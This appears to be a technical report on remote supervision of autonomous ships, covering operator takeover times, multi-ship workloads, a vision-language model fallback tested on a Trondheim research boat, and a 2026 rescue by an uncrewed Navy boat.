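Even with a working link, a remote operator who gets an alert has to find out what is happening before taking control, and the ship keeps moving in the meantime. IMO's code calls for "ample time" to do this without giving a figure. The few relevant studies report times from under a minute to several minutes, partly because some participants were already at the controls and others were in their cabins.

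### Between the alert and the first command

A takeover has four stages: the operator notices the problem, understands it, decides what to do and acts. For example, an operator receives an alert about an object ahead of a cargo ship, turns to the relevant screen and sees a fishing boat crossing from starboard. The chart shows a shoal on that side. The operator would usually turn to starboard, but because of the shoal decides to slow down instead, then switches the ship to manual control and reduces power. Checking the chart delays the response, but an operator who skipped it might run the ship aground.

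Understanding the situation is the hardest stage to speed up. Researchers call the resulting knowledge situational awareness and commonly divide it into three levels. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drone fleets, describes them as perceiving the relevant elements, understanding their meaning and anticipating their future state. An officer who has been on watch for an hour usually has all three. Someone who has just looked up from another task may see three ships within seconds but not know where they will be in five minutes.

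People who only watch tend to lose this awareness. An officer who is steering has to know the ship's speed and heading, because the next order depends on them. A supervisor may not need either figure for hours while the software works, and so stops keeping track. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues write in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* that researchers have long accepted that people supervise highly automated systems poorly because their minds drift. Zhang and Xu (2025), who reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships, also point to boredom and the loss of "ship sense", the feel for a vessel that people get from being on it. They found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

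The operator may also have missed something the software did. Suppose the ship left its route ten minutes ago to avoid a line of fishing nets. An operator who takes over and sees only that the ship is off course may steer it into the nets. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) proposes logs that let operators review what a system did in their absence and its level of certainty. The proposal is sensible, but the paper does not test it, and a long log would take time to read.

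A remote operator can make the right decision and still carry it out wrongly. *FleetScape* describes how operators must mentally rotate the picture in front of them to match the vehicle's orientation. On a chart with north at the top, a ship sailing south turns towards the left of the screen when it turns to starboard, so an operator in a hurry can easily push the joystick the wrong way.

### Twenty seconds or sixty

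The most informative experiment took place at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) report its general results in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) used data from the same laboratory to work out how often people took over in time.

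The participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games. They supervised a simulation of milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal. The simulated ferry was 8.4 metres long and travelled at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This was reasonable, but it left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which would hit it if the participant did nothing.

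Participants had 20 or 60 seconds from the start of the danger to the collision. Some watched one ferry among fewer than ten other boats, while others watched three ferries among fifteen. Some got a warning that the software needed help. The table shows the share who took control before the collision.

| Time available | Ferries supervised | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | 100% | 75% |
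| 20 seconds | Three | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | Three | 100% | 100% |

Everyone took control in time when they had a minute, but nobody did when they had 20 seconds, three ferries to supervise and no warning. That combination is plausible, since the frozen radar in the earlier example would not have set off a warning either.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. If the 32 sessions were spread evenly over the eight combinations, each figure describes four people, and 75 per cent means three of them. Cheng and colleagues also mention ten sessions in which the collision came before the takeover, but the percentages in the table work out to about six. Veitch (2023) has published the raw data, so somebody could check. The direction of the results is more secure. Veitch and colleagues also found that people did worse with three vessels, with less time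 and without a decision-support system. But the people with three ferries also had heavier traffic to watch, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of extra ferries from the effect of heavier traffic.

Participants who took control in time could still be too close to the other boat. Cheng and colleagues counted the distance as safe if it was at least the combined length of the two boats, about 15 metres, when the participant took control. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a participant with 60 seconds had a 69 per cent chance of taking over in time and at a safe distance, compared with 20 per cent for a participant with 20 seconds. In three sessions, the participant took control before knowing how to use it, and the ferry then had a collision.

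Watching for 30 minutes instead of 5 made people more bored but only slightly affected their performance. This is surprising because the researchers chose those times based on psychological studies in which people stayed alert for about 5 minutes and had probably lost vigilance after 20 to 30. The most likely explanation is that half an hour in a laboratory does not reproduce the conditions of a night shift well. The researchers told participants to keep watching the screens, and participants presumably expected something to happen. The researchers also made sure that everyone could see and hear the warning. We can therefore learn little from the results about how long it takes to notice an alert, and nothing about an operator who is away from the screens.

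The navigators did no better than the gamers, but the task was steering a small ferry with a joystick, which gamers are likely to be good at. The experiment did not test deciding whether to risk a grounding to avoid a collision. That decision draws on different knowledge, so seafaring experience may still be needed.

### From the canal to a cargo ship

Sixty seconds was enough to take control in a canal where the other boats moved at about 5 knots. A cargo ship at 12 knots covers about 123 metres in 20 seconds and 370 metres in 60. If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap between them closes twice as fast. A large ship also responds slowly to its rudder and engine, so the operator needs to decide well before the last moment.

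An experiment on highly automated inland vessels by Shyshova and colleagues (2024), cited in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), found that takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Inland vessels spend much of their time in narrow channels, where the person taking over may have only 20 seconds.

For merchant ships, the best evidence comes from captains' memories. Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 qualified masters about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. For the master, such a call resembles a handover from an autonomous ship, because someone else has been running the ship and the master has to take over a situation without having followed it.

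The masters said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. The longest time reported for an emergency was 10 minutes. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

| Time to take over | Basis | Distance covered at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Shorter limit in the NTNU experiment | 123 metres |
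| 60 seconds | Longer limit in the NTNU experiment | 370 metres |
| 2.9 minutes | Average emergency call in the survey | 0.58 nautical miles (about 1,070 metres) |
| 10 minutes | Slowest emergency answer in the survey | 2 nautical miles |

The survey also asked masters how much time they had in their most stressful emergency. On average, they recalled having 8.1 minutes and using 3.1 of them to get to the bridge and understand the situation, which left about five minutes to act. Some had less time than that, and Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers called the master too late in some of the collision emergencies.

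These figures include walking or running to the bridge, which a remote operator at a desk would not have to do. But a master on board can look out of the window and question the officer who called, while an operator ashore who takes over from software has only the alarms and screens. Of the 37 masters who described their most stressful emergency in full, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective. Only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms, and 11 called them ineffective. It is therefore unclear whether the operator would be faster overall.

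The survey's sample is small, nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, and captains may remember responding faster than they did. Their memory can also be selective. When the researchers asked for the usual reasons for a call to the bridge, nobody mentioned fire. It came up only when they asked about the most stressful call. A list of alerts based on the first question alone would have left it out.

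One minute is a reasonable minimum for someone already watching the right ship to take over when the problem is simple. Three minutes is a better starting point for someone who has to be summoned. Both figures assume the person is free.

### When a second ship calls

Fan-out is the usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle. *FleetScape* describes it as combining the time a vehicle is active with the time the operator spends interacting with it. In its simplest form, fan-out is the first time divided by the second. If each ship raises an alert every four hours on average and each alert takes ten minutes to deal with, fan-out is 240/10, or 24 ships.

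That would be a terrible number of ships to give anyone, because alerts don't wait for one another. Suppose the operator is dealing with one ship out of a fleet of *N*. If alerts occur independently, the chance that at least one of the other ships calls during those ten minutes is

1 − exp(−(*N* − 1) × 10/240).

With three ships this comes to 1 − exp(−0.083), or about 8 per cent, and with ten it is 1 − exp(−0.375), or 31 per cent.

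| Ships per operator | Share of time spent on alerts | Chance that another ship calls during an alert | Alerts interrupted by another ship in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | None | None |
| 3 | 13% | 8% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 25% | 19% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 42% | 31% | 6.3 |
| 24 | 100% | 62% | 30 |

Average workload can be a misleading guide to how many ships one operator can handle, because it doesn't show how often one ship interrupts work on another. An operator with ten ships spends less than half of each shift on alerts, but another ship interrupts about six of those alerts. Going from three ships to ten roughly triples the number of alerts but multiplies the interruptions by 13.

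If the operator finishes with the first ship before turning to the next, the second ship waits five minutes on average, and half of the waiting ships would wait longer. At 12 knots, a ship covers one nautical mile in five minutes. If the operator then needs about three minutes to understand the emergency, as the masters did, the total is about eight minutes, nearly all the time the masters had in their most stressful cases.

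An operator can leave a minor alert to deal with a worse one, but must look at the second alert to know that it is worse and, on returning to the first ship, work out again what is happening there. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely operated road vehicles, lists the burden of switching between vehicles among the open problems in its field, along with how many extra operators a centre needs when one vehicle requires a takeover.

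The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that alerts are independent. Fog affects every ship in an area, and a faulty software update may reach a whole fleet on the same day. A shared satellite outage is even worse, because all the ships can call at once.

If three ships call for help independently, both of the others would call during the same ten minutes in about one alert out of 600, or roughly once a month. With ten ships, the chance of all nine others calling is about one in three trillion, so a planner who relied on that figure would never staff for it. But if interference disrupts satellite positioning across the region where all ten are sailing, they will almost certainly all call at once. At ten minutes a ship, the last one waits 90 minutes and travels 18 nautical miles at 12 knots. The interference in the Gulf in 2026 makes this a realistic case to plan for.

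If the outage cuts the data links instead, the ships may all reconnect at about the same time, and the operator would then have to catch up on what each one did while unsupervised.

An owner can reduce the danger by assigning each operator ships that sail in different waters and use different satellite networks. However, an operator who watches ten ships in ten places cannot know the local traffic as well as one who watches a single fjord. A better emergency routine would also help. If the operator first spent two minutes on each of the ten ships to check that it was safe, the last would wait 18 minutes instead of 90.

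### Can one shore crew run several ships?

The companies that want one shore crew to oversee several ships rely on alerts and on self-adjusting screens like the Norwegian ones described earlier, so that one person does not have to watch ten full sets of instruments. When several ships have trouble, a second crew takes some of them. The companies argue that most of a voyage is uneventful, so a person assigned to a single ship would have nothing to do for nearly the whole shift. Boredom weakens attention, so that arrangement would not be especially safe either.

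The Trondheim results support part of this case. When people had three ferries and 20 seconds to act, a warning raised the share who took control in time from none to three-quarters. They had to work out which ferry was in danger and switch the main view to it themselves. Screens that switch automatically would remove both jobs, so a well-equipped centre might do better than the experiment suggests. With 60 seconds, all the participants with three ferries took control before the collision, and a ship in the open sea will often have much longer.

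Better displays may also help a person ashore understand the situation faster. NTNU has developed a workstation for this purpose. Ole Andreas Alsos, one of the researchers, describes it in Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* as a step from experimental setups to "scalable operational solutions". *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) studied another aid, an explanation of why the software proposes a particular manoeuvre. Participants acted as supervisors and accepted or declined the proposal in four traffic situations. The study did not measure how quickly they could react, so it cannot show whether explanations save time in an emergency.

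Every transfer to a second crew is another takeover, which weakens the argument for passing ships to one. The second crew has not been following those ships and must go through the same stages of noticing and understanding. The masters in the survey found a human handover more useful than alarms, but the operator who could give a good briefing is busy with the emergency. It makes sense to leave the ship in trouble with the operator who already knows its situation and transfer the ships that are running normally, because the second crew has time to catch up on those.

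With a second operator ready, a ship in a fleet of ten has to wait only if at least two others call during the first ship's ten minutes, which happens in about 5 per cent of alerts instead of 31. But this works only if the second operator has no alerts of their own. During a regional outage the neighbouring crew will probably be just as busy, and even two free operators would need 50 minutes to work through ten ships. A centre could also separate the jobs. *Introducing ROADS* outlines a proposal for road vehicles with a coordinator, a driving operator and a system operator. For ships, a coordinator could watch the whole fleet while someone else steers the ship in trouble, but the centre would need more staff.

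Zhang and Xu describe a common plan, the "six-ships concept", in which one operator gives each of six vessels about ten minutes an hour. This fills the operator's hour, so an emergency on one ship means less attention for the other five. Even on a quiet day, the operator relies on each ship's alerts for the roughly 50 minutes between checks.

Ferries are a harder case than ocean shipping. Man and Persson studied future remote operations centres for electric vehicle ferries in the Nordic countries, and note that operators may have to supervise several ferries at once. A ferry on a short crossing is often near a harbour or other traffic, where a five-minute wait could use up all the time available.

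As of December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator supervising several vessels robustly in realistic conditions. In their own small trial, five people played a captain responsible for ten ferries but had only one real vessel to override. Other studies are also small. The student thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* divided 13 participants into groups that monitored one, three or six vessels. The research institute MARIN had 12 naval professionals operate a simulated frigate with four uncrewed vessels.

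The Oslofjord demonstration in May 2026 came after Christensen and colleagues had written, and it showed, encouragingly, that a fleet can work in real conditions. Establishing how long a person ashore needs to take over would require a different test, in which ordinary operators, hours into a night shift, have to deal with two ships in trouble at once without notice. The test should record when each ship came under effective control, not just when the operator pressed the button. Until an owner can produce such results, a flag state would be wise to start with two or three ships per operator, and to allow more only if each ship can keep itself safe for as long as it might have to wait.

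## A vision-language model that steers until a human takes over

A ship whose operator is busy elsewhere may have to operate on its own for several minutes, and stopping is not always the safest option. Christensen and colleagues, most of them at NTNU, built a system called Semantic Lookout to choose a manoeuvre for this interval. It uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. They tested the system in a sheltered Trondheim harbour on milliAmpere1, a five-metre electric research boat, and published their results in December 2025. They know of no earlier use of such a model to handle unexpected hazards on a real vessel.

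### What geometry leaves out

Ordinary collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes methods that calculate manoeuvres from vessel motion, the geometry of the encounter and the limits on where a ship can go. A typical program takes the tracks of nearby vessels from radar and AIS, simulates several combinations of course and speed, and picks the one that best balances collision risk, rule-following and effort.

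Such a program treats a buoy with a blue and white flag as a small obstacle. A seafarer knows the flag means that divers may be underwater, so a boat must keep away even from water that looks empty. A burning boat has much the same outline as any other boat but needs a wider berth.

Engineers could train one detector for diver's flags and another for fires, but they could not list every rare hazard in advance. Vision-language models learn from a vast range of pictures and text, so they may recognise a hazard that nobody listed. But they are slow and sometimes wrong, so Semantic Lookout uses one only after an alert, and only for a very limited decision.

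### From the alert to the joystick

The alert is adapted from earlier robotics research by Rohan Sinha, a member of the team. Every one or two seconds, the model GPT-4o describes the camera image in one sentence, limited to what matters for navigation. Another program converts the sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares this list with those for 1,000 ordinary harbour and sea images and calculates

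anomaly score = 1 − similarity to the closest ordinary image.

A score above 0.2375 sets off the alert. The team chose this threshold so that about 5 per cent of ordinary images would exceed it.

In a small test, the team added hazards such as a burning dock, ice sheets and floating containers to ten images, and the software flagged all ten. It also flagged about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary images. At one image every one or two seconds, that rate would produce 72 to 144 false alerts an hour. Many would come in bursts, because successive images look alike, but no operator could work with so many. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more hazards.

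Ten detections out of ten are also weak evidence, since a detector that finds only three-quarters of hazards would get a perfect score in about one in 18 tests of ten hazards. The hazards the team names are large and obvious. If GPT-4o leaves a small flag out of its sentence, the software has nothing unusual to detect. Christensen and colleagues leave a full test of the alert to future work.

After an alert, the software works out where the boat can go. It labels every pixel of one forward camera image as water or not water, then draws many short, straight paths from the bow. It discards any path that comes within 40 pixels of anything that isn't water. It keeps up to 15 of the remaining paths, spread widely across the image, and numbers them. Number 0 means holding station, or staying in place under power.

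The vision-language model receives the numbered picture and a written instruction to prefer 0 if uncertain. Its answer must state the hazard, why it matters and what to do, in at most 15 words each, then give one path number and a confidence between 0 and 1. The boat then follows the chosen path at 1 knot or holds station. This is a fallback manoeuvre in the code's sense of a planned response. It does not change the voyage plan, because only the master may approve changes to it.

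The model chooses only once per alert. If it fails to answer in time or in the right format, or if no path passes the checks, the boat holds station and notifies the remote operations centre.

The operator can use the joystick throughout. The boat adds the two commands together as follows:

thrust = (1 − α) × software's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command.

The value of α rises from 0 to 1 over a set period after the operator moves the joystick. The boat responds immediately, but the operator does not have full control at first. If the software commands 100 units of thrust forwards and the operator commands 100 backwards, the boat initially gets 50 units forwards. The commands cancel out only when α reaches one third.

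At 1 knot this hardly matters, but a heavier or faster vessel would need a quicker change to meet the code's rule on immediate override. If the operator leaves the joystick alone for long enough, control gradually returns to the software. This is useful if the link fails, but it could surprise an operator who only wanted the boat to drift.

### Why the model only picks a number

Restricting the model to 16 choices limits the harm a wrong answer can do. The model cannot order full speed, steer for the quay or make an untested manoeuvre. Engineers can check the path generator and the speed limit separately from the model, and a flag state could approve both without predicting every answer the model might give.

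The limit also removes a task that language models do badly. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, Buchholz and Carlucho (2026) point out that these models cannot judge how long a command should run or whether a robot will drift into an obstacle. In their system, the language model chooses the action, and a separate model of the vehicle's physics is used to work out how long it should last.

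*CORALL* (2026) divides the work similarly for encounters between ships. A language model reads navigation data and risk figures, identifies the type of encounter under COLREG and explains its decision, while a separate layer follows the path and handles wind and waves. The tests used 22 standard encounters of increasing difficulty and a rig with real control hardware. CORALL does a broader job than Semantic Lookout, but its language model works from numbers produced by other instruments, so it does not have to spot a flag.

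The checks on Semantic Lookout's paths miss some hazards. A path over a submerged diver passes because the surface above the diver is water. A path that another boat will cross half a minute later may also pass, because a single picture does not show how anything is moving. A margin of 40 pixels represents a long distance across the harbour but a short one near the bow, where clearance matters most. The team suggests adding radar or laser ranging to measure real distances.

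A University of York project aims to build safety rules into a vessel's control system using logic instead of learned behaviour, so that people can check and explain each decision. Such rules should be easier to certify than a vision-language model. But someone must write a rule for every hazard, and a rule about diver's flags works only if the vessel can recognise the flag.

### Forty scenes from one harbour

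Christensen and colleagues tested the model's part of the system on 40 images taken from the boat. Ten showed a diver's flag and ten showed a person in the water. For the other 20, the team used an image-editing model to add fires or signs, such as a sign closing an area to boats. Staging a real fire would have been dangerous, but a fire added by editing may be easier to recognise than a real one.

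The comparison covered 21 combinations of models and settings from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each described the hazard, its implications and a safe response, and GPT-5 scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 against short answers written by people. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the highest average score, 0.87, but took 59 seconds per answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. OpenAI's models scored highest, which calls for some caution because the judge was also an OpenAI model. However, it was given no information about which company's model had written each answer.

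Scores differed widely between hazards, which the averages don't show. All but one of the combinations scored at least 0.89 on fires, while the best score on diver's flags was 0.62. GPT-4o, which writes the sentences for the alert, scored only 0.39 on the flags. The team suspects that such flags are rare in the models' training data, and mounting them on a blue buoy was unusual.

Some of the worst descriptions still included advice to slow down or keep clear. Because this advice sounds responsible, an operator might take it as a sign that the model had detected the danger. The boat also cannot keep clear of a hazard if the model has mistaken it for a harmless buoy.

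The next test was about choosing a path. At least 11 people looked at each picture, marked every option they considered acceptable and picked the best one. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them had marked it. Each model chose three times, and the boat would hold station unless at least two choices agreed. The team compared the results with those of simple rules that ignored the meaning of the scene, such as always holding station or always taking the path farthest to starboard.

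GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting did best, taking about 16 seconds per answer. The table shows its description score and how often each method chose an acceptable option.

| Hazard (10 scenes each) | GPT-5 low: description score | GPT-5 low: acceptable choices | Always hold station | Always go to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.97 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Diver's flag | 0.51 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | 0.92 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
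| Sign | 0.98 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| All 40 scenes | 0.85 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

The model's overall lead is encouraging but uncertain. With 40 scenes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 52 to 80 per cent and overlaps the intervals for both simple rules. The team also chose the best of 21 combinations based on their results on these same scenes, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5 made only 22 acceptable choices at its highest reasoning setting.

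When a person was in the water, GPT-5 low nearly always described the danger well, but half of its choices were unacceptable. Choosing a path requires relating the hazard to 15 lines on a flat picture, which is harder than writing "keep clear". A good explanation on the operator's screen therefore doesn't guarantee a good manoeuvre.

GPT-4.1 shows the same gap more clearly. Despite its high description score, it made exactly as many acceptable choices for every type of hazard as a fixed rule of always holding station. It also matched the rule's number of best choices. It probably held station nearly every time. Among the models that answered in under ten seconds, GPT-5 at its minimal setting did best, with 24 acceptable choices.

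In scenes with diver's flags and people in the water, always going to starboard did better than any model. This was more because of the scenes than the rule, since much of the water was open and the software had already removed the paths that ran into obstacles. People almost never rated the starboard path as best, and with signs, the rule was acceptable in only one scene in ten.

The wording of the instruction also affected the model's choices. Telling GPT-5 low to choose a numbered path whenever one was clearly safe reduced its share of acceptable choices from 68 to 59 per cent, while a neutral wording gave 70 per cent. An owner could change the boat's behaviour by editing a few sentences after approval, so the flag state should treat the instruction as part of the safety system.

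### Metres from a fire, and five runs on the water

The team simulated the boat following GPT-5 low's choices at 1 knot in the ten fire scenes. On average, the boat was 0.3 metres closer to the fire after ten seconds, but 1.1 metres farther away after 30 seconds and 3.5 metres farther away after a minute. Holding station left the distance unchanged, while going straight ahead brought the boat 4.3 metres closer and going to starboard brought it 2.9 metres closer.

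On average, the system moved only slightly in the right direction, given that a boat can travel about 31 metres in a minute at that speed. One scene, with a gain of 19.5 metres, accounts for more than half of the total gain, and the other nine gained about 1.7 metres each. The simulation also leaves out the model's 16-second processing time and assumes that the fire stays in one place. All the paths lead forwards from the bow, so the boat cannot turn round and leave, even when that is the obvious choice.

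The team then ran the system on the real boat five times, with a diver's flag on a buoy. Someone raised each alert by hand, so these runs did not test the automatic alert. In the run the team describes, the buoy was to starboard and the model chose path 11, with the advice "Proceed mid-channel left of buoy, slow speed, maintain lookout for divers." This was sensible, because going to starboard would have taken the boat towards the buoy. The operator then took control from shore and brought the boat to a dock.

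The whole sequence worked, but the model took about 30 seconds to answer. In the Trondheim takeover experiment, people with the shorter limit had 20 seconds before the collision, so this answer would have come too late. A cargo ship at 12 knots would cover about 185 metres in that time. Christensen and colleagues recommend starting with a model that answers in under ten seconds, repeating the decision as the scene changes and using a slower model when there is time. The trials did not test this arrangement.

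The same five runs also tested the operator's screens. All five participants, three of whom had never driven a boat, identified the problem to some extent, took over safely and docked without a collision. They preferred the system to having no guidance. But several could not tell whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. They found the text too long to read in the moment. They also missed information on the map while watching the camera view, and asked for the hazard and the boat's path to appear in the camera view instead.

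Confusion about who is steering is particularly serious when a joystick shares control and later gives it back. The study does not show whether the system saves time, because the researchers brought each participant to the controls only after the model had decided and the boat had begun to move.

### When holding station is dangerous

Semantic Lookout responds to nearly every internal failure by holding station. In the dataset, at least 60 per cent of raters marked that option as acceptable in only 18 of the 40 scenes, and in just one of the ten with a diver's flag. If the model failed to answer near divers, the boat would usually do something that fell short of that threshold. The team does not give the raters' reasons, but a boat that holds station keeps its thrusters turning, which is a danger to anyone underneath.

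Outside a quiet harbour, holding station has the dangers described earlier for a ship that has lost its link or is receiving a false position. The models also ran on their makers' servers, so a boat without a data connection could not use them and would hold station whatever the camera showed. Every numbered path depends on one camera, which the team did not test at night, in glare or in rain. An owner would therefore need another fallback state that works without the camera or the model, such as moving slowly to an approved anchorage by radar.

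The team proposes testing a smaller model on board, which would remove the dependence on the link. But smaller models may be worse at recognising when they cannot see. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added artificial fog to 1,000 everyday photographs and asked five small vision-language models to identify an object in each. In the thickest fog, the four models that had been confident on clear pictures did no better than guessing. Their average confidence was still between 0.68 and 0.84, measured from the probabilities they gave their answers.

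This casts doubt on the instruction to prefer 0 if uncertain, because a model that is confidently wrong will pick a path. The photographs did not come from ships and the models were much smaller than GPT-5, so the figures do not carry over directly. When Fauzan and Surya offered an answer saying that the image was too unclear to decide, the models chose it more often as their accuracy fell. A plain "I don't know" worked less well for one of them. A simple improvement would be to give Semantic Lookout a similar answer, separate from holding station, so that the operator would know the camera was useless and the boat could switch to a fallback based on radar.

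### Newer models and a more cautious role

All the models Christensen and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably recognise more flags and answer faster, and anyone with the 40 scenes could easily test this. Better models would not by themselves widen the camera's view, add a path behind the boat or keep the data link working.

Some recognition failures may also have a simple remedy. In *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments*, Knoop, Samuelson and colleagues (2026) tested seven image-recognition models on more than 1,000 pictures from Hawaii. The models did worst on coastal features, which include piers and wharves, but rewording the labels greatly improved several results. Describing the diver's flag in the instruction might help in the same way, although it would not help with unforeseen hazards.

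A more basic limitation is that a single picture cannot show whether a swimmer is drifting towards the boat or whether another vessel has begun to turn. Guan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterVideoQA*, assembled 3,029 video clips from rivers, harbours and open sea, with questions about what is happening, what will happen next and which rule applies. Their system looks up the relevant navigation rules, checks each answer against the video and sends doubtful ones back for correction. The clips average about seven and a half seconds, long enough to show movement but much shorter than most emergencies. Answering questions about a clip is also easier than steering, as the gap between GPT-5's descriptions and its choices suggests.

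Work on steering continues in Trondheim, where SFI AutoShip's *News & Events* (2026) lists October talks on risk-aware AI agents and language-guided collision avoidance. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) considers a more conservative use, in which language models help operators but do not control the vehicle. It reports that the main delay in many sea trials comes from people working out what state the robot is in, what went wrong and whether to continue.

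The evidence from the harbour supports that role better than it supports steering. A short description of the hazard could help an operator who has just switched from another ship, and a wrong description does less harm if the boat does not act on it. Until the operator takes over, ordinary software would have to keep the boat safe, and it would still treat the diver's flag as a small obstacle. A reasonable compromise for now would be to let the model's warning increase the distance that the ordinary software keeps from an object, but never reduce it. A false warning might then delay the boat or leave it less room to manoeuvre, but if the model missed a flag, the boat would be no worse off than without the model.

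## The first rescue by an uncrewed boat, and the duty to save life at sea

When the object in the water is a person who needs help, a ship has to go closer instead of keeping farther away, and the law obliges its master to try to help. On 8 June 2026 an uncrewed US Navy boat picked up two Army aviators off Oman. The Maritime Executive's *USV Rescues Two U.S. Army Helicopter Pilots Who Were Shot Down* describes this as the first known rescue at sea by an unmanned vessel.

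### Two hours off Oman

The aviators were the crew of an Apache attack helicopter that went down near the Strait of Hormuz while on patrol. President Donald Trump said Iran had shot it down. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, announced the rescue the next day in *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026). American forces had rescued both aviators within about two hours, and both were in stable condition. The Navy's regional command and the Army's 82nd Airborne Division led the operation. Task Force 59, the Navy unit that runs uncrewed boats in the region, was one of several units supporting it.

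TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* gives the fullest account of the boat's part in the rescue. The boat was a 24-foot Corsair, the type whose maker ran the eight-boat trial described earlier. Task Force 59 had been using Corsairs in the region only since late March. Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, told TWZ that the boat picked up the aviators and took them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them. He said a Corsair was used because rescuers use the best craft that is closest and quickest. The maker gives the Corsair's top speed as 35 knots, so the boat must have been within about 70 nautical miles when the helicopter went down.

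An official quoted in ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (2026) said the boat located the two aviators, "who were then able to board". This means the aviators were still able to climb.

O'Shea (2026) gives a more vivid account in *Apache Down in the Strait of Hormuz*. In it, the aviators had minor injuries, fastened themselves together and switched on a rescue beacon. The boat set out about ten minutes before the rescue helicopter and homed in on the beacon. O'Shea gives no sources, so the account deserves caution, though a beacon would help to explain how a small boat found two people in open water.

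Even the time of the rescue is uncertain. Read literally, CENTCOM's statement puts it at 7:33 p.m. Eastern time (3:33 a.m. on 9 June in Oman), as does Defense News' *US soldiers rescued after Apache helicopter goes down near the coast* (2026). ABC News gives 7:33 as the time of the crash. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* reports that the helicopter went down at around 7:30 and the Corsair arrived roughly two hours later. A Reuters report carried by Marine Link (2026) cites CENTCOM as placing the crash at around 3 a.m. local time. The Maritime Executive puts it at about 1:30 a.m., two hours before the rescue time in the literal reading of CENTCOM's statement.

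The 7:33 time more likely refers to the crash than to the rescue, because that fits better with what CENTCOM told Reuters. The difference affects how difficult the rescue was. In early June the sun rises there shortly before 5:30, so a boat that arrived two hours after a crash at 3:33 would have made the pick-up in daylight, while a rescue at 3:33 would have taken place in the dark.

### Who was steering

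The Navy has not published how much of the mission the boat carried out by itself. Military officials told American media that an operator was piloting it remotely, according to *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* (Beattie, 2026). TWZ adds that human operators normally supervise Corsairs over a data link, while the manufacturer, Saronic, advertises missions with "minimal human interaction". Software may have followed a route to the area before a person took over for the last few hundred metres, or a person may have steered the whole way. The rescue is therefore good evidence that a boat with nobody aboard can recover people, but little evidence of whether an autonomous captain could.

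It is also not public whether software or a person first recognised the aviators, how many approaches the boat needed, or whether it had a ladder. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Beattie that the boat's role was a surprise, since these craft do surveillance and "aren't necessarily equipped for search and rescue". The same type of boat has since been used in combat. Three Corsairs struck an Iranian naval base in July, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026).

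Military Times also describes a Navy plan to define "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which would set out what each unit may do without waiting for orders. If the Navy disclosed what the Corsair had permission to do in June, and what its operators did themselves, outsiders could judge how much of the rescue the software handled. A timed log of each human command would be even more useful.

### Six steps, unevenly tested

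A rescue at sea has about six steps, and a boat that manages five of them may still leave somebody to drown.

| Step | What it takes | What the June rescue tested |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Reaching the right area and covering it | In part, reportedly with help from a beacon |
| Detect | Recognising a person among the waves | Unclear whether software or a human did this |
| Approach | Coming close without hitting anyone | Yes, but probably with a human steering |
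| Get the person aboard | A low deck, a ladder or lifting gear | Only for people who could climb |
| Care | Warmth, water and first aid | Barely, since both were in stable condition |
| Hand over | Moving survivors to a crewed craft or to land | Yes, by helicopter hoist |

Approaching a swimmer is dangerous because the boat can come down on them as it rises and falls in the waves, and a turning propeller can kill. The usual precaution is to stop the propeller once the person is alongside. On an uncrewed boat, this works only if the stop command arrives and no later command restarts the propeller. A stray command started the engine of the towed boat in California, and the same could happen with a swimmer at the stern. A physical cut-off switch would prevent this, but the boat would then drift while somebody was climbing aboard, and the next wave might carry it out of reach.

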